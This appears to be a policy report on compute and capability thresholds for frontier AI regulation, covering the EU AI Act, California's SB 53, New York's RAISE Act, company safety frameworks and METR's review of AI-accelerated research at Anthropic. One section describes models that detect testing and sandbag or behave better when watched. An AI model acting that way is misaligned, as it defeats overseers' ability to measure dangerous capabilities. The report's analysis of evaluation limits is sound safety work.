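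California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, most of the law's duties apply only to developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, assess those risks and publish transparency reports. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million.

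New York's RAISE Act originally covered models that used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million in computation. In March 2026 the state amended the law to follow California's definition of a frontier model, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendment also replaced a compute-based definition of a large developer with one based on revenue. Large developers will have to publish safety protocols when the law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

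The revenue test keeps the number of heavily regulated companies small even if many models pass 10²⁶. But a well-funded laboratory could train a very capable model before it sells anything, and it would then avoid most of the duties in both states.

None of the rules includes a calculation showing why danger begins at its threshold. *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) found no justification in any of the policies then in place for choosing 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ rather than another figure. The officials who chose the missile threshold could point to the weight of a crude nuclear weapon. The AI thresholds are better understood as the amount of compute used to train the most advanced models of the time, rounded to a power of ten. Training compute for leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year, so the tenfold gap between the European and American figures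 represented only about eighteen months of growth.

### Estimating a model's training compute

For most language models, a simple rule gives a good estimate:

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

Here *C* is training compute in FLOP, *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens, which are the words or pieces of words in the training text. To process a token, the model performs about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, for a total of about six operations per parameter per token.

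Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The estimate is therefore

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

That is nearly four times the EU threshold and 38 percent of the threshold in California and New York. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research center, gives a more detailed count of 4.06 × 10²⁵.

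Some models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for these *N* should include only the active ones. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, its estimated training compute is 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the EU threshold. Counting every parameter would wrongly put it at about 6 × 10²⁵.

A regulator can check such a figure against the hardware by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, the share of that speed they achieved, and the length of the training run. Erben and colleagues report that the two methods usually agree and differ by a factor of two at most. They recommend requiring both, since a large gap between them may reveal an error or a false report.

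Outsiders often don't know a model's parameters or hardware. In those cases, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, infers training compute from benchmark scores, with an average error of a factor of 2.2. The table combines Epoch's estimates with the calculation for V3.

| Model | Released | Estimated FLOP | Above 10²⁵ | Above 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
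| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek V3 | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| Grok-3 | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ (speculative) | Yes | Probably |

Regulators also have to decide which operations count. Pretraining is the long first stage, when a model learns to predict text. Developers then improve the model through fine-tuning, or further training on selected examples, and through reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. Heim and Koessler wanted to count pretraining alone because fine-tuning usually added only about 1 percent more computation and developers repeat it many times. The AI Act's recitals, which guide its interpretation, also count fine-tuning and generating synthetic data, which is training text that models write. Erben and colleagues recommend counting all computation that contributes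 to a model's parameters unless a rule excludes it. Their approach is harder to administer, but a rule that ignored later training would give developers a reason to shift more work to that stage.

### How the thresholds lose their meaning

As developers use more compute to train models, more models exceed a fixed threshold. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, a threshold that only the largest model reaches today will be about a twentieth of the largest model's total in two years. By then many companies will be able to afford that much compute. The threshold will no longer separate the most advanced models from the rest, and regulators will have to supervise older and weaker ones as well.

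As algorithms improve, developers need less computation to reach the same level of ability, so a model below the threshold today may be as capable as one that was above it a few years ago. *The Closing Window* (2026) gives estimates of this progress ranging from threefold to sixtyfold a year. At the lowest rate, matching GPT-4 three years later would take about 8 × 10²³ FLOP, less than a tenth of the EU threshold. At the highest rate, a single A100 chip running at full speed could do it in about four days. That rate is hard to believe as a lasting average, but even the lowest would quickly make a fixed threshold outdated.

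These two trends call for opposite corrections. Every two years, the EU would have to multiply its threshold by about 20 to keep up with the largest models, or divide it by at least 9 to keep covering models of the same ability. A regulator therefore has to decide whether the threshold is meant to identify the newest models or all models with a certain ability.

Heim and Koessler add that a given ability may become less dangerous as defenders gain it too and society adapts. In that case, the threshold could fall more slowly than algorithms improve, or even rise. They also criticize the AI Act for listing hardware efficiency among the reasons to revise its figure. Cheaper chips let more companies reach 10²⁵, but they don't make a model trained with 10²⁵ operations any more capable.

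Developers can also build on computation that someone else has already done. In distillation, they train a smaller model on the output of a larger one. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that distillation could keep capable models below the thresholds, and notes that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 percent of the computation used for pretraining. The AI Act's broad definition only partly solves the problem, because it includes the computation needed to generate training text, which is usually small compared with the computation used to train the larger model.

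A developer can also use more computation when people use the model, a stage called inference. The model may reason at length before it answers, or produce many answers and select the best. *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests that an ability requiring 10²⁶ operations of training in a model that answers directly may require only 10²⁴ in one that uses more computation at inference. These figures are illustrative, not measured. None of the existing thresholds counts inference.

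*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) cites a reasoning test on which results kept improving as computation at the time of use rose 10,000-fold. It also cautions that an older model such as GPT-4 might be unable to make good use of a 100,000-fold increase. Adding this computation to the threshold would be difficult because the total depends on whether each customer asks a short question or runs the model for weeks. The paper tentatively suggests keeping the 10²⁶ threshold and adding a second, lower one for some other systems.

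High inference costs limit how many people can use a model this way, but they offer less protection against an attacker who needs to solve only one problem.

### How many models will pass

In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast how many released models would exceed each threshold. They projected that the compute available for AI would grow about 4.1-fold a year, and assumed that 40 percent of it would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent after that. They divided this training compute among models of different sizes in the same pattern as in 2017–2023, when most of it went to models within a factor of ten of the largest.

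They compared fixed thresholds with a relative one that covers models trained with at least a tenth as much computation as the largest model to date. The table gives their median forecasts, with 90 percent intervals in parentheses.

| Threshold | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10²⁵, total by year's end | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10²⁶, total by year's end | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
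| Above 10²⁷, total by year's end | 0 (0–0) | 2 (0–5) | 10 (1–20) | 27 (9–56) |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest, new models that year | 14 (7–25) | 15 (6–29) | 16 (7–31) | 15 (7–35) |

These are not counts of regulated models. Some developers don't offer their models in Europe, and the AI Act may not apply to video generators. On the other hand, a company that substantially modifies someone else's model may have duties of its own.

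The early evidence fits the forecast well. Kumar and Manning's median forecasts were 23 models above 10²⁵ at the end of 2024 and 45 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's list, whose newest entries date from about mid-2025, contains 33, close to the midpoint. The match may be partly luck, because Epoch AI could not rule out that another 22 models also exceed the threshold. Only Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 have numerical estimates above 10²⁶ on the list.

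Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected that about 30 notable models would exceed the higher threshold by the start of 2027, with scenarios ranging from about 10 to 80. That is close to Kumar and Manning's median of 24 for the end of 2026, although both forecasts draw on the same database. The forecasts have become harder to check because developers rarely report training compute. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (April 2026), Bertuzzi still expected tens of models to pass 10²⁵ in the following months.

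The relative threshold keeps the regulator's workload steady, but one company's decision can change other companies' duties. Before Grok-3, the largest model on Epoch AI's list was Gemini 1.0 Ultra, at 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so a relative threshold would have stood at 5 × 10²⁴. Grok-3 would have raised it to 4.6 × 10²⁵. A new model trained with as much compute as Llama 3.1 405B would have gone from well above the threshold to just below it, with no change in what it could do. Erben and colleagues also warn that leading companies might time or shape their disclosures to move such a threshold.

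### A first filter or a poor proxy

Heim and Koessler defend training compute as an initial filter. In their scheme, crossing the threshold leads to notification, testing and risk assessment. The results, including those from tests against capability thresholds, help determine which safeguards a model needs. A developer could drop precautions that proved unnecessary. They compare this to the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess their risks, without assuming that every large platform is harmful.

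This defense works better for harmless models above the threshold than for dangerous ones below it. Later tests can clear a harmless model, but nobody is required to run them on a model that the filter missed. The Commission's power to designate smaller models helps only if officials learn that a model deserves attention.

Hooker argued that the relationship between compute and risk was too uncertain and changing too fast for a fixed threshold. One of her examples was that Llama-3 8B easily outperformed the much larger Falcon 180B. By the standard rule, Falcon took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and Llama-3 8B about 7 × 10²³, roughly a fifth as much. But Llama-3 8B came out seven months later, so the comparison shows how quickly methods improved and is weaker evidence that compute fails to distinguish models released at the same time.

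Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* counters that the leading language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute, even though some small models beat larger ones. If regulators mainly want early notice of new abilities, this pattern matters more than whether an old model has become easy to match.

Hooker was right that FLOP needed a clearer definition, as the disagreement over fine-tuning shows. She proposed a threshold that automatically follows a percentile of the models released each year, together with an index of several measures of risk. *The Limits of Thresholds*, published by her employer at the time, Cohere, also recommended clearer measurement and thresholds that change over time. Cohere develops AI models, so it had a commercial interest in the outcome. Hooker's index would depend less on one proxy, but regulators would have to agree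 on which measures to include, and some of them could be taken only after training.

Events since 2024 have supported parts of both arguments. Hooker observed that no deployed model met the American threshold, which stopped being true when Grok-3 appeared in February 2025. Her warning about inference has held up better, since two months after her essay OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before answering. Heim and Koessler had expected improvements after pretraining to seldom let a model skip several generations. In 2025, Erben and colleagues, including Heim, acknowledged that the link between pretraining compute and capability had weakened, but still considered training compute the best proxy available before a model is released.

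### Who can change the numbers

The American executive order required the Secretary of Commerce to update its technical conditions "as needed on a regular basis." Updates would not have needed a vote in Congress or the consent of any foreign government. A president can set a threshold quickly by executive order, but the next president can easily abolish it. The general threshold was still 10²⁶ when Trump revoked the order fifteen months after it was issued.

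The Commission must amend the AI Act's thresholds when necessary "to reflect the state of the art." It does this through a delegated act, which it adopts itself and which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member governments object. Heim and Koessler argue that the law calls for a moving threshold, because it defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models.

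Erben and colleagues recommended raising the threshold to 10²⁶ and reviewing it twice a year. They wanted it to capture the 10 to 20 most advanced models, few enough for officials to examine properly. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that 24 models will exceed 10²⁶ by the end of 2026, so even the recommended threshold may soon need revision. Erben and colleagues anticipated this and advised officials to assume that training compute could double between six-monthly reviews.

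According to Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (2025), France and Germany also pressed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio supported a revision too. The Commission planned to brief member governments in September 2025. In February 2026 it listed a review of the threshold among its priorities for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). By April it had not committed to a change.

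The Commission has hesitated to raise the threshold even though it has clear authority, expert advice and support from two of the largest member states. But raising it would release models such as GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B from the presumption of systemic risk while better algorithms make models below the threshold more capable. Companies that plan training runs months ahead also want to know which rules will apply.

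California gave its officials less power to change the threshold. SB 1047, an earlier bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required a state agency to update the definition of a covered model every year by regulation. Drafts of SB 53 let the Attorney General adjust who was subject to the law. Legislators removed that power, according to a California State Assembly analysis, and instead told the Department of Technology to recommend changes each year. Only the legislature can adopt them, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The department's first recommendations are due by January 1, 2027, so this procedure has not yet changed the threshold.

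New York's legislature revised the law's definitions before the law took effect. Besides adopting the revenue test, it dropped the requirement that a model cost more than $100 million in computation. That requirement would have partly adjusted to falling chip prices, because a developer needs more operations to spend $100 million when chips are cheaper. The remaining threshold of 10²⁶ operations does not adjust, so more developers will be able to afford to reach it as chips get cheaper.

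## Capability thresholds for AI models

A capability threshold specifies what an AI model must be able to do for added safeguards or duties to apply. It tracks danger more closely than a training compute threshold does, because the worry is that a model will help someone build a weapon, regardless of how much compute its training took. But it is harder to measure, because a developer has to test the model to learn what it can do, and most capability thresholds are described in words, without a number.

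AI companies wrote the first capability thresholds for themselves. Anthropic published a framework containing them in September 2023, followed by OpenAI that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, such frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Under California's SB 53, each developer that must publish a framework sets its own capability thresholds.

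### What the three frameworks cover

Anthropic's latest policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect in July. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels. A "High" capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and a "Critical" one could open new routes. Google DeepMind rewrote its definitions in September 2025, and its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026), published in April, added a lower tier of "tracked" levels in some domains.

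| Company | Biological and chemical weapons | Cyberattacks | AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (July 2026) | Significant help to people with basic technical training; at a second level, a substitute for the rare experts needed to develop novel weapons | No separate threshold | Replacing all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or doubling the pace of AI progress |
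| OpenAI (April 2025) | High: meaningful help to novices in making known agents. Critical: helping an expert create a highly dangerous new one, or doing the whole job without people | High: removing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks. Critical: finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without people | High: as useful to each researcher as a mid-career engineer. Critical: a superhuman research scientist, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |
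| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Enough help to actors with low to medium resources to add expected harm on a severe scale | Enough help with major attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | AI progress well above historical rates, or replacing any Google AI research team at similar cost |

Numbers appear mainly in the last column. A company can count its researchers, their costs and the months between models, but nobody can safely run the experiment that would show whether a novice could make a biological weapon with a model's help. The figures in Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons only describe the scenario: a team with millions of dollars, expertise that perhaps hundreds of people have, and harm at least comparable to COVID-19.

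A revision can remove even the numbers used for AI research. In February 2025, Google DeepMind gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an example of substantial acceleration. The September revision refers only to historical rates. Google DeepMind (2025) described that revision as sharpening its definitions, but the new wording here is less exact.

### From a sentence to a test result

A company applying a phrase such as "significantly help" has to choose whom to test, on what task, against what comparison, and what score counts as significant. Suppose evaluators ask biology graduates to plan ten laboratory steps. Those working alone get each step right 25 percent of the time, and those using the model 60 percent. If a real attempt requires all ten steps, and success at one step doesn't affect the others, the chance of success rises from 0.25¹⁰, about one in a million, to 0.6¹⁰, about 0.6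 percent. That is more than a 6,000-fold increase, but the attempt would still nearly always fail. Two careful evaluators could disagree about whether the increase is significant, and more testing would not settle it.

Anthropic originally specified some of its tests in advance, but dropped this approach in October 2024, explaining that predefined tests could miss new risks or give warnings too early. Its staff instead had to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold. Anthropic also dropped a safety margin that required tests to give warning while a model's effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) was still about a sixth of the dangerous level. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges in its log of revisions that it had not designed the tests in one domain to establish that margin, and that it could not predict the margin confidently with its techniques.

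OpenAI also relies on judgment. In an announcement about cyber capabilities, it said it had concluded from test results and expert assessments that it could not rule out the Critical level. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. Acting when a capability cannot be ruled out is more cautious than waiting for proof, but it also makes the decision depend on how hard the company tries to rule the capability out.

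A model's ability to do AI research has been especially hard to judge. When Anthropic decided in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate an entry-level researcher's work, it admitted that this required assessments "more subjective than we would like." Its risk report that month relied partly on a survey of how people used the model. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions. METR's earlier research had also shown that it is hard to get accurate answers to such surveys.

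OpenAI's Critical level for AI research has a similar weakness. The essay *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that the framework has no criterion for a "superhuman" research scientist, although models already exceed people at many narrow tasks. It also objects that outside organizations tested GPT-5.5 for biological and cyber risks but not for self-improvement. Outside testing would fix only the conflict of interest, because the testers would still need a definition of "superhuman".

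### Why test scores expire

A company could avoid some of this vagueness by using a score on a published test as its threshold, but the score might not stay useful for long. ARC-AGI-3, which measures reasoning in unfamiliar interactive environments, shows the problem, although it is not a safety test. When the ARC Prize Foundation introduced it in March 2026, people could solve all its environments and the most advanced models scored below 1 percent. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent.

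A common simplified formula for test scores gives the share of tasks an AI model completes as 1/(1 + e^−(*a* − *d*)), where *a* is the model's ability and *d* is the difficulty of the test. The score is 0.7 percent when ability is 5 units below difficulty, 50 percent when the two are equal, and 99.3 percent when ability is 5 units above. Another 5 units would add less than one percentage point. Steady gains in ability therefore produce scores that barely change at first, then rise quickly, then level off. A threshold of 50 percent gives little warning before a model reaches it and cannot distinguish among the more capable models that come later.

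The score also depends on the software around the model. Astra scored 100 percent with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3 percent with the standard one, so it would have exceeded an 80 percent threshold only with the adapted setup. The adapted setup is more relevant to a safety test because a determined attacker would also adapt the software, but using it makes every rating depend on how much effort the testers put in.

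Companies have the same trouble with their own tests. According to a LessWrong thread quoted by wunan, Anthropic had reported that all its AI research tests were close to saturation, where models score too near the maximum for a test to tell them apart. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that AI research abilities were also getting harder to measure. Evaluators can write harder tests, but each needs its own cutoff, and someone has to judge which score matches the old cutoff.

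Scores can also be misleading if a model detects that it is being tested. It might deliberately do badly on a dangerous task, which researchers call sandbagging, or behave better than it would in ordinary use. This makes low scores less reliable than high ones, because a model that completes a task without cheating has the ability, while one that fails may lack the ability or be withholding it. Companies rely on low scores to rule out dangerous capabilities.

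Anthropic writes in its policy that AI "may increasingly have the ability to detect and manipulate testing." Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes. OpenAI made sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance on tests, one of its research categories in 2025. A fixed passing score doesn't protect against this problem, because the same score can reflect a different level of capability once models can manipulate the test.

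### Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated progress

If AI systems speed up AI research, other dangerous capabilities may arrive sooner than expected. Anthropic therefore has a threshold for the pace of AI progress and has reworded it several times.

| Date | Anthropic's threshold |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | No threshold for AI research; a related one for models able to copy themselves and operate independently |
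| October 2024 | A new threshold for models that can significantly advance AI development |
| March 2025 | Two levels: automating entry-level research, and dramatically accelerating progress |
| February 2026 | Compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| April 2026 | Doubling the rate of progress in overall capabilities, as distinct from researchers' productivity |
| July 2026 | As before, but not met if AI merely offsets a slowdown from other causes |

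Under the current text, Anthropic can meet the threshold in two ways. The first is a model that could replace its entire research staff at competitive cost. The second requires Anthropic to "observe or expect" a doubling of the pace compared with two baselines: the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and the fastest such rate it has observed over at least three generations of models. Automation must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

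Progress compounds, so doubling its rate means squaring the yearly gain. In Anthropic's example, a threefold increase in compute and a threefold improvement in algorithms produce a 9-fold gain in a normal year. Doubling the rate fits two such years of progress into one, for a gain of 9 × 9 = 81-fold. In the 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the normal gain was roughly 35-fold a year and the threshold was about 1,000-fold. The older wording included a number that outsiders could check, though even the company found effective compute difficult to estimate.

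The July revision narrowed the threshold. If progress would have fallen to half its usual rate without AI tools, and the tools kept it at that usual rate, they would have doubled the pace, but Anthropic would not count the threshold as met. It reasoned that such a trend might continue without accelerating. This fits its aim of detecting the start of runaway self-improvement, which it concedes "has proven difficult to operationalize." The narrower version is less suited to showing how much the company already depends on AI to do its research.

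### What METR found

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside check on any company's capability threshold so far. METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, interviewing employees and studying internal data. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it would not be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes the figures.

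The main measurement came from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that Anthropic tuned its models less closely to the tests than other companies did. A combined index is less affected when one test saturates, but many of the tests in Anthropic's version were nearing saturation at the same time.

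METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration, with substantial uncertainty. That share matters because the policy has two baselines, the past pace of progress and the pace expected without AI. If the pace doubled and AI supplied 80 percent of the increase, the pace without AI would have been 1.2 times the past pace, so AI made progress only about 1.7 times as fast (2 ÷ 1.2). On these figures, Anthropic had roughly doubled its past pace but had not doubled the pace it would have expected without AI.

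Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thought the company had already crossed the threshold. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) compares current progress with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. Her conclusion is reasonable if that is the only baseline. With both baselines, METR's central figures are somewhat below the threshold, but its range extends to both sides of it.

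Anthropic's public risk report in August put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR, which also saw the private version, calculated that its figures implied a factor of 1.97. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic wrote in the private version that its central estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that exceeding 2 overall seemed plausible. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but considered it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by July 15. Most of the researchers involved at both organizations leaned toward thinking they had not. The uncertainty in the measurement was far larger than the difference between 1.97 and 2, so the figure could not establish whether the models had crossed the threshold.

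### Meeting a threshold by expectation

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that autumn and had to describe its risks to investors. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of the company's securities filing. On October 26 the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterward. On November 2 it added that this had happened before and that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10 it announced that it had met the threshold.

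Anthropic based this decision on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models," not on what it had observed from current ones. A day earlier, it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain. The decision does not contradict that assessment, which covered only one model.

There is a good argument for counting expectations, because test scores reflect only work that researchers have already done. A company that waits for a clear trend may learn of an acceleration months too late. But outsiders can check an observed trend more easily than a forecast. Anthropic did not tell investors which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when. It also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including forecasts, to avoid helping other developers. As a result, the public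 has little basis for judging Anthropic's decision.

Anthropic does not have to stop when its models meet the threshold. It plans to log and analyze all critical AI development, attempt ambitious security projects, test its models' alignment systematically, and get better at finding ways around its safeguards than the outsiders it pays to look for them. If it redacts important parts of a risk report on models past the threshold, it must give at least one external reviewer a nearly complete copy, and the reviewer must publish an assessment. Anthropic recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, such as protecting models against theft by well-resourced attackers, but says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

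### Who changes the rules

Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy since September 2023, five of them in 2026. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects most of the directors. Anthropic must publish a new version by the day it takes effect. At OpenAI, an internal safety group reviews proposed changes and makes a recommendation to the company's leadership, which decides. A commentary on *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the new tracked levels but calls the governance section thin and criticizes the reliance on internal judgment. These companies don't need a government's consent, so they can revise their thresholds much faster than the members of the MTCR or the Wassenaar Arrangement can.

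Critics accuse companies of using this freedom to loosen their commitments as their models approach the thresholds. Anthropic originally promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. It removed that general promise in February 2026. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the removal broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions.

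Anthropic replies that overall risk depends on every developer. If it paused alone, it says, companies with weaker protections would set the pace of AI development, and it would lose the ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. It still promises to delay if it has clear evidence that it leads its competitors, or strong evidence that all relevant competitors have contained the risk, but it acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell whether those conditions hold. This collective-action problem already existed in 2023, when Anthropic made the original promise.

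An earlier change came even closer to the release it affected. On May 14, 2025, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that its next security standard had to stop. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that standard. Anthropic argued that in the biological scenario it feared, many people would misuse the model, probably by getting around its safeguards rather than by stealing it, and that few employees could steal it anyway. The reasoning is plausible, but the timing makes it hard for an outsider to tell whether Anthropic made the change because it understood the risk better or because it could not otherwise meet the standard.

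OpenAI faced similar criticism in April 2025, when it first revised its framework. It dropped the "low" and "medium" levels, as Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported, and moved persuasion, such as political manipulation, out of the framework. Mowshowitz objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the company was downgrading important risks and that its list of changes was incomplete. OpenAI had said in its announcement that it would handle persuasion through its rules for model behavior, limits on political use and investigations of misuse. It also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, but promised to announce any such change and keep its own protections stronger.

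Some revisions made the rules stricter. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its trust the power to demand external reviews, and Google DeepMind's tracked levels add an earlier warning. Companies also haven't always moved a threshold to avoid reaching it. Anthropic declared that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, and OpenAI conceded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities. The criticism that companies change their rules to avoid being bound by them applies more to what they must do after reaching a threshold than to how they define it. Before Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold, it had already removed the promise that might have forced it to pause.

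### A waiting period of 60 to 90 days

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that the law require every leading developer to carry out risk assessments, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside the company. He also proposed giving the government power to block risky training, and making companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the company's plans to mean that it will accept embedded evaluators on its own but wants the other measures to cover the whole industry. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture."

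The proposed wait is about as long as a thorough outside assessment. METR's work at Anthropic took 78 days, while Anthropic asks reviewers of its risk reports to comment within 30 days. A wait much shorter than 60 days might end before evaluators finished, unless they could start before the company completed the model.

Although 90 days is easy to measure, it is hard to decide when the period should begin. "Much stronger" is another verbal standard, and a company could release several modest improvements instead of one large one. The effect of a fixed wait would also change with the pace of research. If research moves twice as fast, a company gives up as much progress in 90 days as it once would have in 180. It would then have more reason to argue that its new model was not much stronger than the last.

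## Update procedures compared, and which suit AI capability thresholds

Governments have changed thresholds, or tried to, in at least eight ways, and researchers have proposed a ninth, indexing the threshold to the largest AI models. Some procedures need the consent of every member of a regime, while others let one government act within weeks.

| Procedure | Speed | Who can block a change | Usual direction | Openness to lobbying |
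|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus of member states (MTCR, Wassenaar) | About 14 months for the missile revision of 1992–93; Wassenaar members normally decide once a year | Any member | Missile values fixed; computer limits up | Companies need to persuade only one government to stop a change |
| Standing expert group (SAGSI) | No new values since 1977 | The Board of Governors | None so far | Mainly by governments that would pay for inspections or undergo them |
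| National rule with notice to a legislature (American computer limits) | 60 to 180 days after the report; at least 16 months in all for the 2009 increase | Congress, by passing a law | Up | High; companies supplied the forecasts |
| Delegated power for an executive body (American chip rules, EU AI Act) | One year between the first two chip rules; no EU change by April 2026 | In the EU, Parliament or the member governments | Either way | High, and often out of public view |
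| Scheduled review (California) | Yearly recommendations, the first due by January 1, 2027 | The legislature, by doing nothing | Not yet known | High; everyone knows when to lobby |
| Expiry unless renewed (American 56-bit encryption allowance of 1996) | Two years, fixed in advance | Whoever has to approve a renewal | Back to the default rule | Heaviest before the deadline |
| Value indexed to the frontier (proposed) | Every three months in one version | Nobody, once in force | Up | Low, though companies can time their disclosures |
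| Replaced metric (computers, AI chips) | One year for chips, about seven for computers | Whoever can block the underlying rule | Looser for computers, tighter for chips | High; companies hold the technical data |
| National reinterpretation (large drones) | As soon as one government decides | Nobody outside that government | Looser | High; companies need to persuade only one government |

The formal procedure is a poor guide to how fast a threshold will change, because a fast procedure helps only if someone with influence wants to use it. The significant quantity has stayed the same even though the IAEA's Board can decide most questions by majority vote. Wassenaar members, who need unanimity, accepted the American computer limit of 2002 within nine months. Higher computer limits helped companies in many member countries, whereas a smaller significant quantity would have burdened the governments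 that had to approve it.

Members also need time after a consensus vote to write the result into national law. In the European Union, this includes translation into 24 languages, according to Expertise France, the French government's technical cooperation agency. Russia's vetoes have led to talk of a "Wassenaar minus one," according to the issue brief *Export Controls Beyond Security*. A consensus rule for AI capabilities would likewise let any member veto a change it expected to hurt its own companies.

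### Lobbying over who may change the number

Companies care about who can revise a threshold as well as about its value. California's legislators removed the Attorney General's power to adjust the scope of SB 53, dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030, and raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million, all to "address opposition concerns," according to the California State Assembly analysis. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that the law had become weaker after lobbying by the technology industry.

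The opponents had a reasonable concern, since an official who can redefine a law's scope may extend it to companies that legislators never intended to cover. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a bill that addresses this concern. The Secretary of Energy could propose a replacement for the bill's threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but Congress would have to approve it by joint resolution. This is much stricter than the 1998 computer law, which required only a report and a waiting period.

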